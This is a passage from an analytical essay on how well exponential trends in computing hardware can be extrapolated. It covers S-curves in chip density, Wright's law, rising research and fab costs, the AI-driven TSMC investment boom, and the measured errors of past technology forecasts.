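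- The capacity of DRAM, a computer's main memory, grew almost exactly exponentially per dollar for many years and then slowed. A textbook they quote describes the same slowdown in capacity per chip, which quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. These are compound rates of 59, 41 and 19 percent a year.
- The cost of SRAM, a faster type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990.
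- The cost of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories and prices rose. They had stayed comparatively flat since then.

Muehlhauser and Rieber added newer processors to Koh and Magee's data and judged from a chart that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They did not test whether the growth rate was constant. Nagy and colleagues had rejected a constant rate for the earlier part of the same record. The two findings are compatible, since a moderate bend is easy to overlook on a chart that covers many powers of ten.

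Growth in computations per dollar may also have lasted longer than the other trends because the measure is broader. Engineers can improve it with faster clocks, more cores, better designs or cheaper production, so it can keep growing when one of these methods fails. Clock speed has no such alternatives. Someone who looks back over many measures and picks one that is still growing will therefore tend to pick a broad one, and may wrongly expect the narrower trends behind it to last as long.

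### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Clock speed and DRAM both looked exponential for years before they slowed, as a logistic curve does. With a ceiling L and an initial continuous rate b, the logistic's growth rate at size N is:

growth rate = b × (1 − N/L)

When a quantity on a logistic curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen by only 10 percent, but it can grow only tenfold more, or 3.3 doublings. The table shows a logistic curve that starts at 1 percent of its ceiling, with b set so that the doubling time would be two years if there were no ceiling. The last column shows an exponential that starts at the same level and doubles every two years.

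| Years since start | Logistic, share of ceiling | Growth rate, share of b | Doublings left | Exponential, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 6.6 | 1% |
| 6.9 | 10% | 90% | 3.3 | 11% |
| 10.1 | 25% | 75% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 13.3 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 99% |
| 19.6 | 90% | 10% | 0.15 | 891% |

The logistic curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling only about three months later than the exponential. By then its doubling time has lengthened from 2 years to about 2.2. Few measurements of computing progress are accurate enough to show such a change. The commercial test and Nordhaus's own index differed by more than that for the same decade.

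The formula does allow an estimate of the ceiling, because a forecaster who knows b can work out N/L from the current growth rate. But suppose the true rate is 90 percent of b and the measurement could be a quarter too high or too low, which is roughly the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips. The measured rate could then be anywhere from 68 to 113 percent of b. At the lower end, the forecaster would conclude that the quantity has reached about a third of its ceiling. At the upper end, growth would seem to have sped up, with no sign of a ceiling.

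By the time a logistic curve's growth rate has halved, the slowdown is much easier to detect, but only one doubling remains before the ceiling. Even then, the curve could be something other than a logistic. Power-law growth also slows, but it has no ceiling. Staircase growth has flat periods, and an observer during one cannot tell whether another step will follow.

A forecaster can do better with outside knowledge of the ceiling. The number of people who use a new product often follows an S-curve, and it cannot exceed the number of potential customers. For a technology's performance, the forecaster has to get the ceiling from engineering or physics.

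### S-curves in Intel's chips

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted S-curves to a record that already contained several slowdowns. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the Fairchild or Intel chip with the most transistors per square millimetre. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014. They used density rather than the number of transistors per chip because chip area had also grown, doubling every 8.3 years.

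They first fitted two exponentials, with the rate changing in the early 1970s. Density doubled every 17 months in the first phase and every 33 months in the second. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months and then every 25, close to Moore's doubling times of one and two years. But the exponentials for density deviated systematically from the data, and every chip since 1999 lay well above the line.

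A sum of two logistic curves fitted better. Burg and Ausubel put the midpoints of the two growth pulses at 1979 and 2008, and each pulse took 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Looking more closely, they found six pulses. Each took about six years on average to go from 10 to 90 percent, and density typically rose about tenfold from one to the next. After each pulse, density barely grew for at least three years. They tentatively link the pulses to advances including the planar transistor of 1959, the silicon-gate technology in Intel's first microprocessors, and the use of ultraviolet lasers to print circuits in the 1990s.

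The comparison used the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). Like the BIC, it penalises extra constants and gives better models lower scores. The two exponentials scored −26, the two logistic pulses −40 and the six pulses −46. By the usual conversion, the 14-point gap favours the two pulses over the two exponentials by a factor of about 1,100, and the 6-point gap favours the six pulses over the two pulses by a factor of about 20.

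These factors are less trustworthy than their size suggests. Burg and Ausubel's likelihood formula treats the errors of different years as independent. Nagy and colleagues found that assumption false for their own series, and a run of related errors can easily look like a pulse. The six-pulse model also has 18 constants, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel chose starting values for the fit with an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by level stretches, which biased the search towards steps. And because the data come from two companies, a flat period may reflect the gap between one firm's product generations. Burg and Ausubel give good evidence that density grew unevenly, but weaker evidence that there were exactly six pulses or that each was logistic.

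Burg and Ausubel then treated each of the six pulses as a single point and fitted one larger S-curve through them. The curve suggests that transistor density will level off after one or possibly two more pulses. They call this a "speculative leap", and the problem from the previous section is acute here, because six points barely constrain the ceiling of a logistic.

### Do successive S-curves add up to an exponential?

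Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. He argues that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing. He counts five technologies since 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Other supporters call this move from one curve to the next "technology jumping" and point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to do it.

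The sum of many S-curves can be close to an exponential. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling c times as high as the last and arrives D years after it. Over the long run, performance then grows c-fold every D years, a continuous rate of (ln c)/D. If the ceiling rises tenfold every seven years, performance doubles about every 2.1 years. The long-run rate stays constant only if any change in ln c is matched by a proportional change in D.

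Burg and Ausubel's six pulses provide a rough test. The table compares the midpoints and ceilings of neighbouring pulses. For the sixth pulse, it uses the two-pulse model's ceiling of 10^7 transistors per square millimetre. The six-pulse results give 10^9.95, almost certainly a misprint, because the confidence interval beside it runs from 10^6.9 to 10^7.0.

| Midpoints of the two pulses | Years between them | Rise in the ceiling | Implied doubling time |
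|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 and 1972 | 6 | 19-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1972 and 1980 | 8 | 8-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1980 and 1991 | 11 | 11-fold | 3.2 years |
| 1991 and 1999 | 8 | 22-fold | 1.8 years |
| 1999 and 2008 | 9 | 15-fold | 2.3 years |

Over the 42 years, the ceiling doubled every 2.2 years on average. Successive pulses kept density growing, but the doubling time between neighbouring pulses varied by a factor of more than two.

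This explains why forecasts based on the limits of a single technology can be too pessimistic. An engineer in 2004 could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising, but would have been wrong to predict that computations per dollar would stop growing, because manufacturers turned to multiple cores. However, as Burg and Ausubel note, only certain tasks can be divided efficiently among several cores. Programs that had to run one step at a time therefore benefited less than the growth in computations per dollar suggests.

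The argument does not explain why a successor should appear on time. Companies want a better technology whenever the old one stops improving, but demand does not guarantee that one can be built. Nordhaus's figures include a long period in which no adequate successor came. Inventors had been building mechanical calculators since the seventeenth century, but until the 1940s the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The market was already large, with manufacturers selling about 780,000 calculating machines between 1911 and 1920. DRAM and hard disks also had large markets when their costs stopped falling at the old rate.

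A chain of S-curves is also easy to find in hindsight, because the number of curves is flexible. In Nordhaus's list of technologies, the microprocessor is a single stage that began in 1971 and was still going in 2006. Burg and Ausubel divide roughly the same period of chip-making into one and a half pulses or four, depending on the model. Almost any history of continued growth can therefore fit a chain of S-curves, and any pause can count as the gap before the next one. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters predicted the next technology, its ceiling and its date.

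In each past transition in Nordhaus's data, computers were already using the new technology while the old one was still in use. Vacuum-tube computers appear in 1942, two years before the last relay machine. Transistor computers appear in 1956, five years before the last vacuum-tube machine, and microprocessors in 1971, eight years before the last computer built from separate transistors. A forecaster who expects another such transition within a few years should therefore be able to point to working machines that use the new technology.

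## What drives the growth, and what happens if the drivers weaken?

Past growth is a reason to expect more only if its causes persist. Engineers and economists have offered four main explanations for the growth of computing power: transistors could shrink by the same proportion many times over, chipmakers adopted Moore's forecast as a target, computers and their users kept pace with the chips, and manufacturers kept gaining experience and spending more on research. All four can be true at once, but they differ in what would end the growth and whether more money can speed it up.

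### Shrinking by the same proportion

To fit twice as many components on a chip of the same size, engineers have to halve the area of each one, which means shrinking both its length and its width to √(1/2), or about 0.71, of their former size. After n such steps, the chip holds 2^n times as many components, each 0.71^n times its original length. Ten steps give 1,024 times as many components at 1/32 of the length. Twenty steps reduce a line 10 micrometres wide to about 10 nanometres.

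This square-root reduction rule helps explain why chips kept improving by the same proportion while most machines did not. A chip contains a huge number of copies of a few simple parts, so a better way of printing small features improves nearly all of them at once. A car has thousands of different parts, and no single change improves them all. For about 30 years, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power (Dennard scaling).

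But the rule does not determine how long each step takes, and shrinking was never the only source of growth. In Moore's 1975 breakdown, finer lines accounted for only 5 of the 16 doublings since 1959. If shrinking were the only source, growth would continue at whatever pace engineers could manage until components approached the size of atoms. Extra spending could make them reach that limit sooner, but it could not increase the number of steps left.

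### The forecast as a target

Coordination between companies helps to explain the regular pace, and it made Moore's forecast partly self-fulfilling. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years early has paid for equipment nobody can use yet, and one that is late delays everyone else. If all of them expect density to double every two years, each knows when to be ready. In the 1990s, the American chip industry began to publish joint roadmaps, and later international ones, that set out what each generation would require and when.

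Competition keeps manufacturers on schedule, because a company that expects its rivals to keep to it has to do the same. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says customers expect predictable gains in performance per watt and per dollar with each generation, and may avoid a manufacturer for years if it misses one generation's gains.

But an industry can only meet a target that is technically feasible. Carmakers could not build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol by agreeing on a roadmap. Chipmakers fell short of Moore's 1975 forecast in the late 1970s, and the makers of DRAM and hard disks could not maintain their old rates of improvement either. Coordination also works for any feasible pace, so it does not explain why the interval settled at two years rather than four. If coordination matters a great deal, growth could slow well before the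 physical limits, because suppliers who doubt that the next generation will arrive on time have reason to delay their own investments, and those delays will make it late.

### Bottlenecks in computers and markets

Better chips are useful only in computers that can exploit them. Memory, connections and cooling have to keep up, programs have to keep the processors busy, and people have to buy enough computers to pay for the next generation. Some computer scientists therefore argue that sustained exponential growth in computing requires exponential growth in chips, computer systems and the community of users. The slowest of the three limits overall growth.

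Suppose a program spends half its time calculating and half moving data to and from memory. Calculation speed doubles every two years and memory speed every four. After ten years, calculation is 32 times as fast and memory 5.7 times, but the program runs only 9.6 times as fast. Moving data now takes most of the running time, so further gains in calculation speed help less. Over the next ten years the program speeds up by a further factor of 6.5, close to memory's 5.7.

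Software can hold a system back in a similar way. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, examined in 1967 what happens when only part of a program can run on several processors at once. If a share p of the work has to run one step at a time, n processors speed up the program by:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If p is 10 percent, ten processors make the program 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, later observed that people with more processors often work on bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. If the extra data divide neatly among the processors, n processors do p + (1 − p) × n times as much work as one in the same time, or about 90 times as much for a hundred processors. Growth at the system level therefore depends heavily on what people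 use computers for.

Because the number of users tends to follow an S-curve, manufacturers need new products, or new uses for old ones, to keep sales growing.

The three levels are conditions for growth more than causes of it. They don't explain why memory, software or sales should grow exponentially. They are useful to a forecaster because a slowdown could begin at any of them while transistors are still shrinking on schedule.

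### Learning from production

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the same rule applied to any product:

C = C₁ × Q^(−w)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (all the units made so far), C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w is a positive constant. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For illustration, if w were 0.8, that factor would be 0.57, so each doubling would cut the cost by 43 percent.

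Time does not appear in the formula, but it enters if production grows steadily. Suppose cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

C = C₁ × (Q₀ × e^(gt))^(−w) = C₀ × e^(−wgt)

where C₀ is the cost at the start. Cost therefore falls exponentially at the continuous rate wg, and it halves every ln 2/(wg) years. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the result to production that fluctuates. With w = 0.8:

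| Growth of cumulative production per year | Continuous rate g | Rate of cost decline wg | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.076 | 9 years |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.324 | 2.1 years |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.555 | 1.25 years |

Costs may fall exponentially over time regardless of how much manufacturers produce, or they may fall because manufacturers produce more. Past data rarely separate these two explanations. Lafond and colleagues studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production typically grew exponentially and fairly smoothly, so forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production performed about equally well.

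Cumulative production is smooth partly because it includes all the earlier years. If annual output has long grown by 50 percent a year, the total to date is three times the latest year's output (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on). If output then falls 20 percent below trend for a year, the total is less than 7 percent lower than it would have been.

For the same reason, cumulative production lags behind changes in annual production. If annual output stays at its latest level, the cumulative total still rises by 33 percent in the next year, then by 25 percent, then by 20 percent. The cost keeps falling, but as a power law instead of exponentially. With w = 0.8, the total has to multiply by 2.38 for the cost to halve, so the next halving takes 4.1 years instead of 2.1, and the one after that takes 9.8.

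The formula supports such predictions only if experience causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues note that causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Expected sales may also encourage companies to spend on research, which lowers costs. They cite work on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured there by the number of new patents each year, did not grow exponentially.

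### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have also measured the research behind Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper, in which Bloom and colleagues set out the calculation, starts from an accounting identity:

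growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the average earnings of male graduates so that higher pay alone does not count as more research. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that the number of transistors per chip doubled steadily every two years, a continuous rate of 35 percent a year, rather than estimating growth year by year. If growth held steady while research rose 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. If growth actually slowed during the period, as Burg and Ausubel's density figures suggest, productivity fell even more.

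The size of the fall depends on which research spending is included. Many companies in the sample also did unrelated research, and only 8 percent of Intel's patents in 2010 were for semiconductors, compared with 75 percent in 1970. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose only 8-fold, compared with 26-fold on a broader measure. Intel's spending alone rose 347-fold, but that reflects the growth of a young company that accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

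The most detailed reply is a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. It mainly objects that Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first.

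In a response printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They defended the narrower claim that sustaining exponential growth takes more and more research. That claim is the relevant one for forecasting computing power, because a forecaster wants to know how much effort the next doubling will take. The effort rises whether one describes new ideas as harder to find or as smaller relative to a much better chip.

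Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold figure. Starting from the 8-fold estimate, they suppose that half of semiconductor research now concerns solar cells, sensors and other products, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the average researcher has also become a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved into software, the rise disappears. But these two adjustments are hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues themselves consider it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. Even if a loss of talent explained part of the rise, companies would still need more researchers for each doubling, so the explanation would not help a forecaster much.

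Patent records raise a separate challenge to the claim that research productivity is falling. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked patenting by all US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. The magazine Asterisk concludes from an earlier version of the study that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. That may be true of the whole economy, but it has little bearing on chips, where the outcome being measured is technical rather than economic. Research productivity could also fall despite a steady flow of patents if each patent yields a smaller percentage gain in density.

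### The cost of a factory

Like research, the cost of building chip factories has grown. Moore described a second law, which he attributed to the Intel board member Arthur Rock. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), the law is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A factory cost around $4 million in the late 1960s and early 1970s, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to an article on the industry forum SemiWiki. One that makes the newest generation of chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion in 2026, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. An increase from $4 million in 1970 to $30 billion in 2026 is a doubling every 4.4 years, or about every 5.6 years after inflation.

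An expensive factory can still make cheap transistors. If the cost of a factory doubles in four years while transistor density quadruples, and the factory processes the same area of silicon, the factory cost per transistor halves. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that the economics behind more expensive factories had helped to lower the cost per transistor. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), the analyst Ben Bajarin argues that this no longer holds. His firm estimates that the cost per transistor has fallen little for several chip generations and is now rising in the newest ones.

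Even as transistors get cheaper, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If a manufacturer builds the same number of factories each year and spends a constant share of its revenue on them, its revenue has to grow at the same rate, which is 19 percent a year. Moore's law therefore depends directly on the market, because chipmakers could not have kept building without more and more customers. This also sets an eventual limit, since no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

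### When the inputs stop growing

If growth has depended on exponentially rising inputs, it should slow when they stop rising. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) draws this conclusion from the research figures for the whole economy, and the same figures give a rough estimate for chips.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore required about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Suppose that this pattern continues but companies freeze their research at its current level. The next doubling then takes 2.1 years, and each later one takes 14 percent longer than the last. This is again power-law growth:

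N(t) = N₀ × (1 + t/14.9)^5.16

If research effort stopped rising, the number of transistors would grow 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and 81-fold in twenty years instead of 1,024-fold. The dispute over what counts as research changes this result only modestly. The twenty-year figure is 128-fold using the estimate that effort rose 8-fold, and 68-fold using the estimate that it rose 26-fold.

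The calculation assumes that research productivity depends on how far the technology has already come. If productivity instead falls because companies grow old and bureaucratic, it would keep falling even during a pause in progress, and the slowdown would be worse. A new technology could make research more productive again, as the transistor did after the vacuum tube. Physical limits could make it less productive than the calculation predicts, because a smooth formula fitted to past effort doesn't account for them.

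### What the AI boom should do

Spending on AI is now raising several of these inputs quickly. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the largest maker of chips designed by other companies, expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026. TechSpot reports that TSMC has raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. The company has also committed another $100 billion to its site in Arizona. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that this money will pay for at least four more plants.

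If geometry determines the size of each step, this money should have little effect on it. The money could shorten the interval between steps, but hardware would then reach the physical limits sooner.

If coordination matters most, large and reliable orders should help keep new generations on schedule, because suppliers can count on buyers for the next one. But the same orders make it profitable to produce more of the current generation. TSMC is building more plants for its 3-nanometre generation, which is older than the 2-nanometre chips planned for Arizona. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) describes expansion in all three places and the conversion of older production lines. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports plans for another 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan. These investments increase total computing power without improving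 the best chip.

The boom also makes demand less of a limit on growth, so other limits matter more. TechSpot describes advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, as one of the biggest constraints on AI chip production. If so, spending more on transistors alone would do little to increase the output of finished AI chips until packaging catches up.

Wright's law implies that a production boom lowers costs, but with a delay. Suppose annual output had been growing by 50 percent a year and now doubles every year. Cumulative production rises by 67 percent in the first year, 80 percent in the second and 89 percent in the third, so the rate of cost decline takes several years to approach its new level. The effect also depends on which past production counts as experience. AI chips are a young product, so their cumulative total can double quickly. But they share most of their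 manufacturing methods with other chips, which companies have already made in enormous numbers, so the boom adds proportionally much less to experience with those methods.

Progress should also speed up if companies spend some of the new revenue on research. If TSMC kept research at a constant share of revenue, its research budget would grow by about 40 percent in 2026, far above the industry's long-run trend of 6.8 percent. Taken literally, the identity used by Bloom and colleagues implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But they accept that a sudden increase could achieve less, because teams would duplicate one another's work and companies would hire less able people. If research effort doubled at once and then stayed flat, the figures above imply that the growth rate would return to its old level after about seven years and keep falling. Progress would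 stay faster only if research kept growing faster than before, or if new tools, possibly including AI itself, made researchers more productive.

Little of the recent increase in spending can raise chip production immediately. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) reports a construction period from 2027 to 2031 for a possible new plant in Texas. Chips on sale in 2026 therefore come mostly from plants that companies began before spending rose. Wei has also acknowledged that adding up all his customers' forecasts would overstate real demand. If orders fall short, the new plants will still add to cumulative production, but chipmakers will have less revenue to pay for the next generation's research and factories.

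## How accurate have extrapolations of computing trends been?

Researchers estimate how far off a trend line is likely to be by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. The error they should expect depends heavily on whether a technology that falls below its trend in a bad year later returns to it.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

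Let y be the natural logarithm of a product's price after inflation, and μ its average change per year, which is negative if the price is falling. There are two simple ways to add randomness to an exponential trend:

Fixed line: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here e(t) and n(t) are random shocks that average zero. In the first model, prices scatter around a fixed line. If a shortage makes the price 20 percent too high this year, the best guess for next year is still on the line, so the price has to fall unusually fast to return to it. Someone who knows the line exactly is off only by a single year's scatter, even fifty years ahead. In the second model, next year's price starts from this year's, so an overshoot of 20 percent stays in every later price unless another shock cancels it.

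A fixed trend line and a model that allows for lasting setbacks have the same average rate, and they can look alike over a short record. But a factory that opens late usually delays what comes after it, and hard-disk prices did not return to their old trend after the Thai floods of 2011. The fixed line leaves out such lasting setbacks, so it makes long forecasts look much more certain than they are.

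In the random-walk model, the natural forecast for h years ahead is the latest value plus h times the average past change. It can go wrong in two ways. First, h new shocks will arrive. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of s and are independent, their variances add up to s²h. Second, the forecaster has to estimate μ from m past changes, and an average of m changes has a variance of s²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Therefore:

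variance of the log error = s²(h + h²/m)

Suppose s is 0.2, or roughly 20 percent a year, and the forecaster has 20 past changes. For ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6. The standard deviation is 0.77, so a typical error is a factor of e^0.77, or 2.2, in either direction. For twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 400/20) = 1.6, and the typical error is a factor of 3.5. About two-thirds of outcomes should lie within these factors, and about 95 percent within their squares, 4.7 and 12.5. If the same 20 percent scatter surrounded a fixed line, a forecaster who fitted the line to 20 yearly values would expect typical errors of only a factor of 1.3 at ten years and 1.4 at twenty.

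A forecast with a large error in the level of price-performance can still have only a modest error in the date. If price-performance doubles every two years, an error of a factor of 3.5 corresponds to 3.6 years of progress. For a technology that improves by 5 percent a year, the same error would correspond to 26 years.

### Fifty-three technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random-walk model on yearly costs or prices of 53 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They used six years of data (five yearly changes) to forecast every later year in the record, then moved forward a year and repeated the procedure. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead.

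Prices of some products fluctuate much more than others, so the raw errors are not comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the noise measured in the six years before the forecast. If the model is right, dividing again by the square root of (h + h²/m) should make the errors for all technologies and horizons follow the same bell-shaped curve, Student's t distribution. It has thicker tails than the normal distribution because the forecaster estimates the noise from very few years.

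The errors grew with the horizon in the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the model implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and added a term for them:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

The v's are independent shocks, and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over to this year. Some carry-over would appear even if prices moved at random from day to day, because many of the records are yearly averages. A price drop in December barely changes that year's average and shows up mostly in the next year's.

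With θ = 0.63, the pooled errors fitted the t distribution well. Farmer and Lafond chose this value to match the size of the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. But that choice did not guarantee that one value would work at twenty different horizons. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gives a θ of only about 0.25, which they rejected statistically because the observed errors were too large. They suspect that θ differs between technologies, but the records are too short to measure it for each one.

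For long records and long horizons, the correction multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. The table gives typical error factors under both versions for a forecast based on 20 past changes, using the noise levels Farmer and Lafond measured for three kinds of computer hardware.

| Yearly noise s | 10 years, independent shocks | 20 years, independent shocks | 10 years, θ = 0.63 | 20 years, θ = 0.63 |
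|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the example above) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.24 (transistors) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.32 (hard disks) | 3.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.38 (DRAM) | 4.4 | 11 | 7.2 | 26 |

Hardware prices are noisy partly because they fall fast. Across the 53 technologies, the noise rose by about 0.76 for each unit increase in the yearly rate of decline. That relationship implies a noise level of about 0.28 for a product whose price halves every two years, so 0.2 is a favourable assumption for computing.

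Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. This suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable, since old data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had kept changing. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, although few of the records are long enough to test such forecasts.

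The sample also makes technology look a little more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware.

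### A change of regime

The formula assumes that μ stays constant, even if the forecaster has measured it badly. Suppose price-performance has doubled every two years but starts doubling every three years on the day of the forecast. The forecast will be 3.2 times too high after ten years and 10 times too high after twenty. With s = 0.2 and independent shocks, both misses are less than twice the typical error, so the forecaster could easily mistake the slowdown for chance.

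If growth stopped, as it did for processor clock speed, the forecast would be 1,024 times too high after twenty years. That is 5.5 typical errors, which is practically impossible under the formula. Farmer and Lafond point out that their records contain several changes of trend, so the pooled errors include the effects of those changes. The errors therefore partly account for the kinds of break that occurred in those 53 technologies during the recorded period, but not for a physical limit that none of them had reached. They also caution that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less.

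### Forecasting from time or from production

A forecaster who believes Wright's law would extrapolate from cumulative production rather than time. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six cost formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. In the first, which they call Moore's law in a generalised sense, cost falls exponentially with time. Two others use cumulative production, one of them with a one-year delay. A fourth uses annual production as a measure of economies of scale. The fifth combines time with cumulative production, and the sixth combines annual with cumulative production.

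Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but the exponential in time was close behind. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year for every formula they compared. They left out the formula combining time with cumulative production because it forecast poorly. It had fitted past data well, but only because its extra constant let it fit noise in the data. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so knowing how erratic a product's costs had been would help a forecaster more than choosing the right law.

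Both laws did well because production had usually grown exponentially too. Lafond and colleagues measured the relevant rates separately for 51 technologies, and the table shows their results for three kinds of hardware. The rates are continuous, w is the exponent in Wright's law, and the noise is the part of the yearly change in cost that each law leaves unexplained.

| | Growth of cumulative production | w | Cost decline implied by Wright's law | Measured cost decline | Noise, time only | Noise, Wright's law |
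|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.608 | 0.911 | 0.554 | 0.593 | 0.314 | 0.364 |

Accounting for production barely reduces the noise for transistors and DRAM, and it makes the fit worse for hard disks. Over all 51 technologies, forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than forecasts that ignored production, even though Lafond and colleagues used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

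The expected errors are also nearly the same. If X is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, the variance of a Wright's-law forecast error is:

s²(h + (sum of future X)² / (sum of squared past X))

If X has the same value g every year, the fraction becomes (hg)²/(mg²), or h²/m, and the formula is identical to the one for extrapolation over time. Wright's law would have an advantage if the growth of cumulative production varied a lot, because the forecaster could then see how costs responded, but cumulative totals smooth out most fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is about √tanh(g/2) times that of growth in annual production, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For DRAM, g is 0.626, so the factor is 0.55. Growth in annual production had a standard deviation of 0.253, which predicts 0.139 for cumulative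 production, and the measured value is 0.133.

The similar accuracy of the two laws in the past is therefore little help in deciding which to trust in a production boom, when their predictions would differ.

### Moore's forecast for 1975

Moore used six years of data to forecast that a chip would have 65,000 components in 1975, and by his own count he was almost exactly right. Even with s as low as 0.2, the formula gives a typical error factor of 2.8 for a ten-year forecast based on so little data, so his accuracy was due to luck as well as insight.

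The result also depends on counting the CCD memory that Moore plotted for 1975. His next forecast was less accurate. He expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by 1980, but it slowed almost at once. Over five years, annual doubling would have multiplied the number of components by 32, while doubling every two years multiplied it by 5.7. Moore expected some slowing before 1980, so his error was smaller than the ratio between these figures.

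### Moravec's $1,000 brain

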